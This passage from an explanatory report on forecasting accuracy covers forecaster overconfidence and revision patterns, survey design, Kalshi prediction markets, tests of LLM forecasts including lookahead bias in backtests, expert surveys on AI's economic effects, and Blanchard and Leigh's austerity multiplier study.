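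These findings are harder to reconcile with Campbell and Moore's than they may appear. Suppose a forecast sits in the middle of a one-point range and the forecaster gives that range a 53 percent chance. If the probabilities follow a normal distribution, the stated standard deviation is about 0.7 points. For the outturn to land in the range only 23 percent of the time, the standard deviation of the errors would have to be about 1.7 points, roughly 2.5 times as large. The variance would then be about 6 times the stated one. That ratio is well above Del Negro's highest average, even though it is supposed to cover all horizons together, including those at which he found too much caution.

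Campbell and Moore's data include the turbulent 1970s, which may explain some of the difference, but some is probably due to their method. Del Negro's analysis is the better guide because it separates forecasts by horizon and gives forecasters credit for the probability they put on neighbouring ranges.

### The questionnaire affects the answers

Both studies assume that forecasters have probabilities in mind and copy them onto the survey form. Knüppel and Pavlova (2026) show in *Survey Design and Professional Forecasters* that the form changes how confident forecasters seem.

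In 2014 the Philadelphia Fed halved the width of the ranges for one measure of inflation, from 1 point to half a point. A forecaster who had been spreading probability over four ranges should now have needed about eight. Instead, the average number rose only from four to five. Stated uncertainty fell sharply for that measure but stayed about the same for two other measures of inflation, whose ranges had not changed. Knüppel and Pavlova summarise the effect with an equation:

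stated standard deviation = c × (width of ranges)^γ

γ would be 0 if the width of the ranges made no difference to the stated standard deviation, and 1 if forecasters always filled in the same number of ranges, whatever their width. The estimate is 0.56, so halving the width cuts the stated standard deviation by about a third (0.5^0.56 = 0.68).

Survey design therefore explains some of the apparent overconfidence. But when Knüppel and Pavlova adjusted all the answers to a constant width of 1 point, forecasters still understated their uncertainty at longer horizons. The table, calculated from their results for 1983 to 2024, gives the number by which the average stated standard deviation would have to be multiplied to match the errors. A number below 1 means forecasters overstated their uncertainty.

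| Date of forecast | Inflation | GDP growth |
|---|---|---|
| First quarter of the previous year | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| Third quarter of the previous year | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| First quarter of the same year | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| Third quarter of the same year | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Fourth quarter of the same year | 1.1 | 1.1 |

These factors exclude the worst years, 2022 for inflation and 2020 for growth, and most would be larger if those years were included. They agree fairly well with Del Negro's results. His ratios of two to four compare squared quantities, so the equivalent factors are their square roots, 1.4 to 2.

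The form also makes it hard to tell whether forecasters recognised how uncertain inflation had become after the pandemic. Knüppel and Pavlova point out that in 2022 many panellists put a high probability on the top range, which had no upper limit. Researchers have to guess how high these panellists thought inflation might go. This makes it harder to interpret Del Negro's finding that forecasters' stated uncertainty about next year's inflation did not rise dramatically from 2020 to 2022, which looks like a serious failure.

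Panellists also give a single-number forecast alongside the probabilities, and the two do not always agree. Clements (2025), in *Inconsistent survey histograms and point forecasts revisited*, considers whether forecasters update the probabilities late. If they do, some of the ranges that look overconfident are merely out of date.

Forecasters can largely avoid overprecision. Moore and Swift (2017), in *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition*, found that forecasters of political events were overconfident by only about 3 percent, and by 1 percent if they had training and worked in teams. Their questions were different from the ones economists answer, so this does not prove that the same training would eliminate economists' overprecision.

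### Why the average forecast moves slowly

Forecasters who know the limits of their forecasts may still be slow to change them. Nordhaus found that revisions tend to follow one another in the same direction, which suggests that many forecasters are slow. Coibion and Gorodnichenko (2015), in *Information Rigidity and the Expectations Formation Process*, offer an explanation that does not require anyone to be irrational. They use the same equation as Abiry and colleagues to test whether revisions of the average forecast predict its remaining errors. The equation's coefficient b would be 0 if everyone had all the available information and used it well. For American inflation about a year ahead, they estimated b at 1.2, so when the average forecast rose by half a percentage point, it was typically still 0.6 percentage points too low.

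In their theory, b also reveals how quickly forecasters absorb information. Suppose news implies that inflation will be 1 point higher, and the average forecast moves by a fraction k of that point. The revision is k and the remaining error is 1 − k, so:

b = (1 − k) ÷ k, which means k = 1 ÷ (1 + b)

With b at 1.2, k is 0.45, which means forecasters as a group absorb 45 percent of the news in the first quarter. If they absorb 45 percent of what remains in each later quarter, 30 percent is left after two quarters and 9 percent after a year. *What Can Survey Forecasts Tell Us About Informational Rigidities?*, an earlier paper that followed forecasts after particular economic shocks, found a longer delay, with half of the error disappearing in six months to a year.

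The theory has two versions. In one, people update their forecasts only occasionally because gathering information takes effort, and k is the share who update in a given quarter. In the other, everyone updates constantly but sensibly gives each signal of the economy's condition limited weight, because the signals are imperfect.

The first version does not describe professional forecasters well. In *Overreaction in Macroeconomic Expectations*, Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues (2020) found that only 2 percent of SPF panellists left their growth forecasts essentially unchanged from one quarter to the next. For the measure of inflation that Coibion and Gorodnichenko used, the figure was 5 percent. The theory would need about 55 percent. Some of the revisions may be routine adjustments to new data, but forecasters are clearly not submitting the same forecasts for months.

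The speed of revision also varies a lot between quantities. Bordalo and colleagues estimated b at 0.44 for GDP growth, which implies that forecasters absorb about 70 percent of the news in a quarter. For consumer price inflation, b was 0.29, too small to distinguish from zero. The survey's consumer price forecasts began only in 1981, so the slow response in the longer inflation series may be partly due to the 1970s.

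### How individuals can overreact while the average underreacts

If imperfect signals were the whole explanation, forecasters' own revisions would not predict their errors, because a forecaster who knew of such a pattern could correct for it by revising more or less. Bordalo and colleagues tested this on 22 sets of forecasts from the SPF and the Blue Chip survey. As before, a positive b indicates underreaction to news and a negative b overreaction.

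| Forecast, SPF | b for the average forecast | b for individual forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| GDP growth | 0.44 | −0.15 |
| Consumer price inflation | 0.29 | −0.19 |
| Industrial production | 0.71 | −0.16 |
| Unemployment | 0.82 | 0.34 |
| Three-month interest rate | 0.60 | 0.27 |
| Ten-year interest rate | −0.02 | −0.19 |

For the average forecast, b was positive in 17 of the 22 sets, but for individuals it was negative in 14, so overreaction was the more common pattern among individuals. Some of the estimates are too imprecise to mean much, and individuals clearly underreacted in forecasting unemployment and short-term interest rates.

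A panel's average forecast can underreact even when every member overreacts. In an invented example, all the panellists start by forecasting growth of 2 percent, and actual growth will be 3 percent. Each then sees a different noisy signal of actual growth. The signals are so unreliable that each panellist should move only 30 percent of the way towards their own, but everyone moves 45 percent.

| | Signal | Best forecast from that signal | Forecast given | Error |
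|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 5 | 2.9 | 3.35 | −0.35 |
| Ben | 1 | 1.7 | 1.55 | 1.45 |
| Average of a large panel | 3 | 3 | 2.45 | 0.55 |

Ana and Ben both move their forecasts too far, given how little each knows. But across a large panel the noise in the signals cancels out, so the average signal is exactly right and the average forecast should move to 3. It moves only to 2.45 because no panellist can see the others' signals. In this example b is 0.55 ÷ 0.45 = 1.2 for the average forecast and (0.30 − 0.45) ÷ 0.45 = −0.33 for individuals.

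Mistakes in filling in the survey could produce false signs of overreaction. If someone types 2.5 instead of 2.3, the upward revision and the forecast are both 0.2 points too high, as though the person had overreacted to good news. To check for this, Bordalo and colleagues used revisions of the forecast for one quarter to predict errors in the forecast for another, and still found overreaction.

Researchers disagree about why forecasters overreact to news. Bordalo and colleagues propose that people give too much weight to whatever outcomes the latest news has made more likely, and estimate that forecasters react about 50 percent more than they should. Broer and Kohlhas, in *Forecaster (Mis-)Behavior*, also find that forecasters revise too much, but that they react too strongly to some public information and too weakly to the rest. They explain this pattern by proposing that forecasters overrate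 their own information. Adam, Kuang and Xie (2025), in *Overconfidence in Private Information Explains Biases in Professional Forecasts*, separate the SPF panel's responses to public and private information. They similarly find that forecasters overreact to what they know privately, but also that they stay too attached to their previous views.

Economists' overconfidence in their own information would explain both their narrow ranges and their excessive revisions. It fits less well with the caution Del Negro found at short horizons.

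Economists disagree about whether individual forecasters overreact to news. Jeff Fuhrer, in research for the Boston Fed, found that those in the American and European surveys significantly underreact. He emphasizes how forecasters adjust towards the previous survey's average, which Bordalo and colleagues treat as a separate influence. The slow movement of the average forecast is therefore better established than any account of individual forecasters' errors.

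### Do forecasters say what they believe?

Forecasters may have reasons not to publish their best guess. An economist who wrongly predicts a boom is probably more likely to keep the job if everyone else predicted one too, which encourages forecasters to stay close to the consensus. Frequent changes of mind can also look incompetent, so forecasters have a reason to revise in small steps.

Other forecasters gain from standing out. Suppose growth has a 50 percent chance of being 2 percent, a 25 percent chance of being 1 percent and a 25 percent chance of being 3 percent. The press celebrates whichever of twelve forecasters comes closest, and ties are broken at random. If all twelve say 2 percent, each has a one-in-twelve chance of winning. Anyone who switches to 3 percent has a one-in-four chance, though the average size of their error doubles from 0.5 to 1 point. Forecasters will keep switching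 until about six say 2 percent, three say 1 percent and three say 3 percent. Their forecasts then differ even though they all have the same information and agree about the odds.

Laster, Bennett and Geoum developed a theory of this kind in *Rational Bias in Macroeconomic Forecasts* (1999). They found that forecasters in the industries likely to gain most from publicity strayed furthest from the Blue Chip consensus. Lamont's *Macroeconomic Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters* (2002) found that forecasters made more radical and less accurate predictions as they became older and better established, which suggests that younger forecasters have more to fear from being wrong alone. Age might also change people's confidence or methods, so the pattern does not prove what motivated them.

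Bordalo and colleagues used several tests to see whether incentives could explain their results:

- The SPF publishes forecasts without names, while Blue Chip names its forecasters. If reputation caused the overreaction, it should be weaker in the SPF. Individual b for the ten-year interest rate was −0.19 in the SPF and −0.18 in Blue Chip, and for high-quality corporate bonds it was −0.22 and −0.14.
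- Staying near the crowd should make individuals underreact to their own information. Most of the results go the other way, and allowing for each forecaster's distance from the consensus did not remove the overreaction.
- Revising in small steps to look consistent should also cause underreaction, especially in forecasts of the current quarter. Individuals overreacted even there.
- Forecasters who fear one kind of error more than the other should be too high or too low on average. For most quantities, the average forecast was not. Interest rates were the main exception, probably because they fell for decades and forecasters did not fully adjust.

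The comparison of surveys is less decisive than it looks, because a bank's economist may send the SPF the same forecast that the bank gives its clients, in which case anonymity makes no difference. It is also hard to tell whether forecasters are following the crowd or learning from it, since moving towards last quarter's consensus is sensible if others know things you do not. Incentives probably explain some of the differences between forecasters, but judging by the tests, they are unlikely to be the main reason the average forecast is slow to change.

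Economists who depart from the consensus usually don't become more accurate by doing so. In *Judgment in macroeconomic output growth predictions*, Pedersen (2024) studied forecasts that economists gave Bloomberg between 2000 and 2022 for American growth in the quarter that had just ended. He treated the median as a stand-in for what standard models would predict, and each economist's distance from it as personal judgement. Fewer than a third of the economists improved their accuracy by using judgement. Those above the median before the first official estimate also tended to stay above it when forecasting the next two. This suggests that an economist who disagrees with the others needs to offer a good reason, though it doesn't show that judgement is worthless, because the median is hard to beat.

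### How far to widen a stated range

Suppose an economist says in January that growth next year will be 2 percent, with an 80 percent chance of falling between 1 and 3. Widening that range by the earlier table's factor of 1.7 gives a more realistic 0.3 to 3.7 percent. The factor is about 1.5 for a similar inflation forecast, but about 2.2 for the SPF's inflation measure with half-point ranges, because the narrower ranges make panellists look more certain. Forecast ranges for the current year need widening by 10 to 30 percent in the first quarter and hardly at all by the summer.

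These are averages for a panel, and individuals differ enormously. Del Negro found that the most confident panellists usually stated a standard deviation below 1 point for next year's growth, while the least confident often stated more than 2. Panellists tended to stay confident or uncertain from survey to survey, so a narrow range may reflect the forecaster more than the economy. In *Can Professional Forecasters Predict Uncertain Times?* (Liberty Street Economics, 2024), Del Negro found that forecasters' uncertainty rises when their errors are about to grow, but only for forecasts up to a year ahead, so unusual confidence about the year after next is no reason to trust a forecast more.

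When an economist gives no range, readers can estimate one from past errors. Knüppel and Pavlova's figures imply that the SPF's average first-quarter forecast of the following year's growth had a root mean squared error of 1.7 percentage points from 1983 to 2024. For inflation, the error was 1.3 points. If the errors were normally distributed, about two-thirds of outcomes would fall within that distance of the forecast. That range would still have been far too narrow for 2020 or 2022, and households and finance ministries can't rely on any fixed multiple of it to cover such years.

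A listener can also allow for slow revisions. If the consensus forecast for growth has just dropped from 2 to 1.5 percent, a b of 0.44 suggests that actual growth will be about 0.2 points lower still. This is only a hint, since Eva and Winkler warn that many such equations fail in later years. The adjustment also applies only to the consensus. When a single forecaster makes the same cut, the best guess is that the cut was slightly too large.

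## Do markets, other forecasters or AI systems predict the economy better?

A finance ministry has to put a growth figure in its budget, however poor the available forecasts are. If economists' forecasts are typically wrong by 1.7 percentage points and every rival's by 2, it should use the economists' forecasts and keep a large reserve. If a rival is typically wrong by only 1.2 points, it should switch to that rival, even if the economists beat every simple forecasting rule. Possible rivals include individual economists with unusually good records, skilled generalists, betting markets and AI systems.

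### Does any economist reliably beat the consensus?

To find out whether the best members of the Survey of Professional Forecasters (SPF) were more than lucky, D'Agostino, McQuinn and Whelan (2010), in *Are Some Forecasters Really Better Than Others?*, examined 309 forecasters who took part between 1968 and 2009. Some quarters are harder to forecast than others, so the researchers scored each forecast relative to the rest of the panel:

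score = squared error ÷ panel's average squared error for the same quarter

A typical forecaster scores about 1 on average, and lower scores are better. To simulate forecasters of equal skill, the researchers then randomly reassigned each quarter's actual forecasts among the people who had answered that quarter. They repeated this for the whole history 1,000 times.

For growth in the current quarter, the forecaster who did better than 95 percent of the panel had an average score of 0.249. Luck could explain that score, since the forecaster in the same position scored between 0.156 and 0.326 in 90 percent of the simulations. Many of the top-ranked forecasters had answered only a few surveys. Among people who had made at least ten forecasts, the best at predicting growth a year ahead did better than luck would explain, but the best at predicting inflation a year ahead did not. The clearest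 sign of unequal skill was at the bottom of the ranking, where a few people did far worse than they would have by chance.

Later research found more evidence of differences in skill. Hounyo and Lahiri (2023), in *Are Some Forecasters Really Better than Others?*, repeated the test, allowing for correlations between different forecasters' errors and between errors in successive quarters, and found convincing evidence that some SPF panellists really are better. Rich and Tracy (2021), in *All Forecasters Are Not the Same*, also found systematic differences in the European Central Bank's survey, but some forecasters did relatively well in calm periods and others in volatile ones. The most accurate forecaster in a calm period may therefore be the wrong choice for a crisis.

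An economist can forecast better than most colleagues and still do worse than their average forecast, which has a mean squared error about 20 percent lower than a typical panellist's for growth and about 40 percent lower for inflation. *Do Any Economists Have Superior Forecasting Skills?* tested individual economists in Bloomberg's surveys against the average of their peers, allowing for how many chances each had to get lucky, and found very little evidence that anyone could beat the average. Some economists are better forecasters than others, but a newspaper that wants one number should usually print the consensus.

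### Are experts better than generalists?

The best-known test of expert prediction was mainly about politics. The psychologist Philip Tetlock began collecting experts' predictions in the 1980s and reported the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). His 284 participants, who commented or advised on political and economic trends for a living, gave him more than 82,000 probabilities. Typically, they judged the likelihood of three outcomes, such as a country's growth speeding up, slowing down or staying about the same. Tetlock compared their predictions with giving all three outcomes equal probability, and with rules that extrapolated from the past. He also asked experts about countries and subjects outside their own field.

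The experts did little better on their own subjects than experts from other fields did, and Tetlock found no area in which they clearly beat even crude extrapolation. Economists predicted virtually no better or worse than political scientists, journalists or historians. Style of thinking mattered more than profession, and people who combined many ideas and doubted all of them predicted better than people who explained everything with one big theory.

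The economist Bryan Caplan objected that Tetlock had deliberately asked hard questions. Experts may know the answers to many easier questions that the public gets wrong, but the study left those out. Caplan also noted that Berkeley undergraduates in the study did much worse than the experts. Tetlock's results are therefore a good reason to doubt that specialists can foresee difficult events, but not to think that anyone's guess is as good as theirs.

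A 2023 study by the Forecasting Collaborative, a large group of researchers, reached a similar conclusion about social scientists. 86 teams received historical data and made monthly predictions for the following year, with a second round six months later. On average they were no more accurate than simple statistical models or the combined forecasts of 802 members of the public. Teams did better if they had expertise in the subject, used simpler models and relied on past data. But they were predicting things like life satisfaction, political polarisation and racial bias during the pandemic, so the study is only indirect evidence about forecasts of GDP or inflation.

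Tetlock later helped identify "superforecasters", people with a proven record of predicting many kinds of events. Most qualified by finishing in the top 2 percent in one year of a forecasting tournament sponsored by an American intelligence research agency. They remained unusually accurate in later years, which is much better evidence of skill than one good result. But the tournament was mainly about geopolitics. Scored contests between superforecasters and economists on growth or inflation are hard to find, so it is unclear which group a finance ministry should prefer.

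### Prediction markets

A prediction market lets people bet on future events, and its prices imply probabilities. On Kalshi, the largest federally regulated one in the United States, a contract pays $1 if a stated event happens. Suppose it costs 40 cents to buy a contract that pays if the Federal Reserve's interest rate is above 4 percent, and 22 cents to buy one that pays if the rate is above 4.25 percent. The 18-cent difference implies an 18 percent chance that the rate will be above 4 percent but no higher than 4.25 percent.

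*Kalshi and the Rise of Macro Markets* (Diercks, Katz and Wright, 2026) compares Kalshi's prices on the day of each data release with the Bloomberg consensus, the median forecast of a panel of economists. The table gives mean absolute errors since 2022, in percentage points. Core inflation leaves out food and energy.

| | Bloomberg consensus | Kalshi, average | Kalshi, most likely outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
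| Headline inflation | 0.081 | 0.069 | 0.063 |
| Core inflation | 0.070 | 0.070 | 0.070 |
| Unemployment | 0.109 | 0.117 | 0.107 |

Kalshi beat the consensus on headline inflation and roughly matched it on the other two quantities. But its advantage is less than 0.02 percentage points and may be luck. The researchers made 18 comparisons across the three quantities, using the average, the median and the most likely outcome with two measures of error. Three differences were significant at the 10 percent level, though chance alone would produce about two.

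Kalshi's record on interest rates looks even better. By the day of every Fed meeting since 2022, its traders had given the highest odds to the decision the Fed then made. Most of these decisions were easy to predict by then, and Kalshi's advantage over the older futures market comes from one meeting, in September 2024, when investors were unsure whether the Fed would cut rates by a quarter or half a point and Kalshi's traders correctly favoured half a point.

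The comparison also puts futures at a disadvantage, because their price reflects the average of the possible outcomes. If there is a 60 percent chance of a half-point cut and a 40 percent chance of a quarter-point cut, the average is a 0.4-point cut, which matches neither outcome. When Diercks and colleagues used Kalshi's average instead of its most likely outcome, the average had a mean absolute error of 0.01 points, the same as futures.

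Traders can read economists' forecasts before they bet, so a market that matches the consensus is not evidence that markets could predict as well without economists. Market prices can also differ from what traders expect, because someone who would lose money in a recession may pay extra for a contract that pays out in one, as people do for insurance. Diercks and colleagues found that Kalshi's probabilities were fairly well calibrated but showed some signs of overstating the risks of high inflation and high unemployment.

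A market's biggest advantage is speed. Kalshi's prices change within minutes of news, while most surveys appear monthly or quarterly. Kalshi's prices also give probabilities for a range of outcomes, which the Bloomberg consensus does not.

None of this shows that markets are better at forecasting a year ahead. By the time the statistics office publishes inflation for March, the month is over and traders have had weeks to look up petrol prices and other clues. That is why the errors in the table are around a tenth of a point or less, while the SPF panel's typical error in forecasting the following year's inflation is 1.3 points. Forecasting a year ahead mostly means judging shocks and policies that have not happened yet. Even about 150 days ahead, Kalshi's interest rate forecasts were only about as accurate as those in a New York Fed survey. Its contracts on inflation over a full calendar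 year began in 2022, so there are too few results to judge them.

Established financial markets have a mixed record at longer horizons. The yield curve has predicted recessions several quarters ahead better than the Survey of Professional Forecasters, but the gas prices implied by financial markets badly misled the Bank of England in 2021. Ang, Bekaert and Wei, cited by D'Agostino and colleagues, found that surveys forecast American inflation better than asset markets did.

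### Why tests on past data can flatter AI

Researchers usually test a forecasting model by choosing a past date, say May 2005, and giving it only the data available then. This is difficult with large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, because their training data include text written long after 2005. A model that appears to forecast 2006 may be drawing on later reports of what happened.

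*Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) gives an example from July 2020, when shares in the photography company Kodak soared after it announced a government loan to make drug ingredients. The researchers gave the model Llama 3.3 only the company's name, its stock market symbol and the date, and asked whether the share price had risen or fallen. The model put a probability of about 99.99 percent on "up", although the question contained no news to base this on. For dates after the model's training data ended, its tendency to give a definite answer fell almost to zero.

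Telling a model to ignore later events does not reliably stop it from using its knowledge of them. *Fake Date Tests* (Eliseev and Seleznev, 2026) introduces a test that gives a model the same economic figures twice, with different dates. In one example, both prompts give an interest rate of 3 percent, growth of 3.6 percent and inflation of 3.5 percent, and ask for the interest rate a year later. One prompt is dated May 2005 and the other February 2030. Both forbid the use of any other knowledge from after May 2002.

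If the model follows the instruction, it has the same usable information both times, so its forecasts should be about the same. If they differ, it has probably used training data about 2005 and 2006. Its answers vary between attempts, so the researchers collected 100 forecasts for each version and compared the two distributions. They did this for 80 quarters between 2005 and 2025.

A second test checks for a subtler problem by letting the model use knowledge up to May 2005 and again comparing that date with 2030. The training data may contain a lot of detail about the policy debates and business conditions of early 2005, but the model will lack such background when it forecasts the real future. A test on past data could therefore exaggerate the model's accuracy even if the model never used information from after the forecast date.

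Three leading open models, from the Chinese developers Moonshot, Alibaba and DeepSeek, failed both tests. A model might fail without having used later information, because the date itself could affect its forecast. For example, it might associate 2030 with science fiction. The researchers checked for this by comparing different future dates and found mostly small effects. A model that used later information could also pass, if that information affected both forecasts equally. But when a model fails, its apparent accuracy in past years is unreliable.

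### How do AI systems do in real time?

The safest way to test an AI system's forecasts is to collect them before anyone knows the outcome. In *ChatMacro*, Alam, Boyle and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo for inflation forecasts every hour from May 2024 to June 2025. They also asked it to "forecast" earlier months using only information from the time, and compared its estimates of current-month inflation with those from a Cleveland Fed statistical model.

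| Months | How the researchers obtained the forecasts | GPT-4 Turbo's RMSE as a multiple of the Cleveland Fed's |
|---|---|---|
| January 2019 to April 2023 | Afterwards, probably within the training data | 1.5 |
| May 2023 to April 2024 | Afterwards, probably beyond the training data | 3.6 |
| May 2024 to June 2025 | In real time | 2.7 |

GPT-4 Turbo was always less accurate than the Cleveland Fed's model, and the gap was much larger when the outcomes could not have been in GPT-4 Turbo's training data. GPT-4 Turbo's real-time forecasts for the next 12 months also hardly changed from one month to the next.

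The older "forecasts" probably drew on information from after the forecast date. When the researchers set the date to May 2021 and asked for inflation a year later, 17.5 percent of the answers gave a rate of 8.6 percent, close to the actual 8.5 percent. Few economists would have predicted such a high figure, since inflation had not exceeded 5 percent in the previous ten years.

GPT-4 Turbo is now an old model, and in this test it could not search the internet. *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) more recently tested four AI agents with internet access. Every hour, the agents estimated sixteen American statistics, including GDP, inflation and house sales, until each was officially released. The first results cover releases from December 2025 to early May 2026.

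The main score compares the share price reaction predicted from each forecast with what share prices did around the release, rather than measuring forecast errors directly. The prediction is based on the past relationship between economic surprises and share prices, so mistakes about statistics that matter to investors count for more. A score of 0 means the forecasts did as well as the Bloomberg consensus, and a positive score means they did better.

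The best agent, based on GPT-5, scored 0.004, effectively a tie with the consensus. The other three scored somewhat lower. The agents tended to do better than the consensus on production and housing but worse on inflation. Consumer prices, retail sales and the Fed's preferred inflation index accounted for 87 percent of the average agent's shortfall.

The researchers also simulated bets on Polymarket, another prediction market. Three of the four agents made more money on GDP than the same strategy did with the Atlanta Fed's estimates, but the strategy made even more with the New York Fed's. This is much less evidence than it might seem from the number of bets, because all 1,423 hourly bets that GPT-5 placed in one period depended on the same GDP figure.

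In the latest round, in July and August 2026, Zhao and colleagues tested another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, both as a single agent and as a team in which one agent did research, another checked it and a third coordinated them. The single agent scored −0.080 and the team scored 0.020. The team's score corresponds to squared errors about 4 percent smaller than the consensus's in predicting share prices.

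The single agent's forecasts strayed too far from the consensus. On the researchers' scale, it predicted surprises averaging 0.97 in size, while the actual surprises averaged 0.62, and it got the direction right only 38 percent of the time. The team of agents predicted smaller surprises, averaging 0.26, and got the direction right 54 percent of the time. Economists who depart from the consensus face the same trade-off.

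AI agents have therefore roughly caught up with economists at estimating statistics that are about to come out. Two months of releases are too few to show that the team's small lead was real, and the agents could use news that arrived after some economists had submitted their forecasts. AI agents may since have overtaken economists, because the tested models are more than a year old and newer ones are much more capable. Like Kalshi's record, these results are no guide to forecasts a year ahead.

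Other kinds of AI have been closer rivals at that horizon, though only in tests on past data. *Deep-π* (2026) describes a neural network, trained on economic data, that forecasts average inflation over the next 12 months. In a test on 2021 to 2023, its forecasts were much more accurate than the SPF's as inflation rose, but the SPF better anticipated the fall. The network used only data up to each forecast date, but its designers already knew about the surge. *LGB+* (2026) compares several machine-learning methods with the SPF and concludes that human forecasters' judgement and up-to-date information give them an advantage when policy changes sharply.

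### What do economists expect AI to do to the economy?

Economists also have to forecast the effects of AI, for which past data are a poor guide. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public about the American economy. Participants gave their overall forecasts, then forecasts for scenarios in which AI progress by 2030 is slow, moderate or rapid. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks.

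The table gives each group's median forecast of average annual GDP growth, in percent.

| | 2025–29, overall | 2025–29, if progress is rapid | 2045–49, overall | 2045–49, if progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5 | 3.3 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| AI experts | 2.5 | 3.7 | 3.0 | 5.3 |
| Superforecasters | 2.5 | 3.7 | 2.5 | 4.0 |
| Public | 2.4 | 3.5 | 2.8 | 4.5 |

The groups agree closely about the next few years, and their forecasts are only slightly higher than the typical official and private forecast of about 2 percent. The largest gap is in the last column, where AI experts expect growth almost 2 percentage points higher than economists do. Even the economists' figure would make a large difference. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, growth of 3.5 percent a year instead of 2.5 would make the economy 25 percent larger by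 2050.

Economists' overall forecasts were modest partly because they gave the rapid scenario only a 14 percent chance. If that scenario added 1 percentage point to growth, it would raise the average forecast by 0.14 points. But they also gave a 47 percent chance to the moderate scenario, in which AI can do almost any freelance programming job that takes a person five days. They expected businesses to adopt AI slowly, as they had with electricity and computers. They also cited shortages of energy and chips, an ageing population and trade wars as reasons for modest growth.

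Forecasters often disagreed more within groups than between them. Karger and colleagues found that the experts' long-run disagreement came mostly from their views on how highly capable AI would affect the economy, and less from their views on how soon it would arrive. Individual economists were also very uncertain. For the rapid scenario, their median 80 percent range for growth in 2045–49 was 1 to 7 percent.

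Only about 3 percent of the 4,866 economists and AI experts the researchers contacted completed the survey, and only two of the 69 economists in the sample came from the group chosen for being well known, so the sample doesn't represent the profession's leaders. The economists who took part were younger and less cited than those invited. Reweighting the answers by experience and region barely changed the main results, but it can't correct for an unusual interest in AI among people willing to spend around eight hours on the survey.

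Nobody can score these forecasts yet, because the first growth figure is an average for 2025 to 2029. American growth so far has been too close to 2.5 percent to show which group is more accurate. The survey will eventually allow a rare direct comparison of economists and superforecasters, but it will depend on their other answers because the two groups' overall growth forecasts are identical.

In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of forecasts about AI. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but were still too cautious, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters had expected the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annual revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count they reached $100 billion by July.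 Todd's forecasts were bolder than most, but he had expected AI to score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, by the end of 2026, and it had scored 94 percent by September.

These results suggest that a good record in forecasting geopolitics may not carry over to a fast-moving technology, and that the rapid scenario may be more likely than the participants in Karger and colleagues' survey thought. But Todd's forecasts all concern one technology over a short period, so an optimist could have done well without much insight. The forecasts also do not cover how much more an economy produces when AI improves, so economists may have underestimated AI and still turn out to be right about growth.

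## How well do economists predict the effects of policies?

A government deciding whether to cut a tax needs to know what difference the cut would make, which even a perfect growth forecast would not show. In the best-documented cases, economists mostly predicted the direction of a policy's effect correctly but did worse on its size and timing. The evidence is more limited than for ordinary forecasts, because nobody can observe the same economy with and without a policy.

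### The missing comparison

Suppose an economist predicts that a tax cut will add 1 percentage point to growth, and forecasts growth of 3 percent for the year. The table shows two possible outcomes.

| | Growth with the cut | Growth without it | Forecast error | True effect of the cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A recession abroad hits exports | 0 | −1 | −3 | 1 |
| Exports boom | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

In the first case, the economist's forecast was badly wrong, but the economist was exactly right about the tax cut. The forecast in the second case was perfect, even though the advice was worthless. Newspapers would probably blame the first economist and praise the second, because they cannot see what growth would have been without the cut.

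Economists usually estimate what would have happened without a policy by looking at countries or firms that the policy affected less. They therefore compare a prediction of the policy's effect with another estimate, often one made by economists with similar theories. Agreement between the two is weaker evidence of accuracy than agreement between a forecast and a published inflation figure.

### Austerity after 2009

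One study found a way to test policy predictions using ordinary forecast errors. In 2010 many European governments announced spending cuts and tax rises to reduce their deficits. Blanchard and Leigh (2013), in *Growth Forecast Errors and Fiscal Multipliers*, asked whether the IMF, where both worked, had underestimated the damage to growth. They took the IMF's April 2010 forecasts for 26 European economies and estimated this equation:

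growth forecast error = α + β × planned budget tightening + remainder

The forecast error covers growth over 2010 and 2011 together. Planned tightening is the improvement the IMF expected in the government's budget balance, adjusted for the business cycle and measured as a percentage of GDP. This is another test of efficiency. The IMF knew about these plans, so β should be 0 if it judged their effects correctly.

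The estimate was −1.1, so a country that planned to tighten by 4 percent of GDP tended to fall short of its growth forecast by 3.3 percentage points more than one that planned to tighten by 1 percent.

Calculating the full effect also requires the fiscal multiplier that the IMF had assumed, which is the percentage by which GDP falls for each 1 percent of GDP of fiscal tightening. Forecasters rarely state this number. Blanchard and Leigh think it was about 0.5, the typical estimate in earlier studies. If so, the true multiplier was about 1.6, and tightening by 3 percent of GDP would have reduced output by 4.8 percent instead of the expected 1.5 percent.

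The effect was probably so large because interest rates were already close to zero in 2010, which left central banks little room to cut them as they normally do when governments tighten their budgets. Many households and firms also could not borrow to keep up their spending. The old multiplier may have been right for the conditions in which economists had estimated it.

Critics questioned how much the result depended on the choice of countries and years. Blanchard and Leigh's own checks show that the choice matters a lot.

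| Forecasts included | β | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| 26 European economies, 2010 | −1.10 | Yes |
| Without Germany and Greece | −0.78 | Yes |
| Without countries in IMF rescue programmes | −0.81 | Yes |
| All 36 advanced economies, 2010 | −0.54 | No |
| European economies, 2011 | −0.47 | No |
| European economies, 2012 | −0.36 | Yes |
| Before the crisis, 1997–2008 | −0.08 | No |

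The weak result for all advanced economies is mostly due to a few unusual cases, such as New Zealand, which had an earthquake. But VoxEU cites later OECD research suggesting that the finding depends on including Greece. The Dutch government's economic research bureau, CPB, found some evidence that forecasters underestimated multipliers in 2009, but less convincing evidence for 2012–13.

Another objection is that the countries planning the deepest cuts already had the worst economic problems, so their growth might have fallen short of forecasts anyway. Blanchard and Leigh controlled for government debt, the cost of insuring against default, the state of the banks and household debt, and β barely changed. This makes the objection less likely but doesn't rule it out, because 26 countries are too few to separate many causes.

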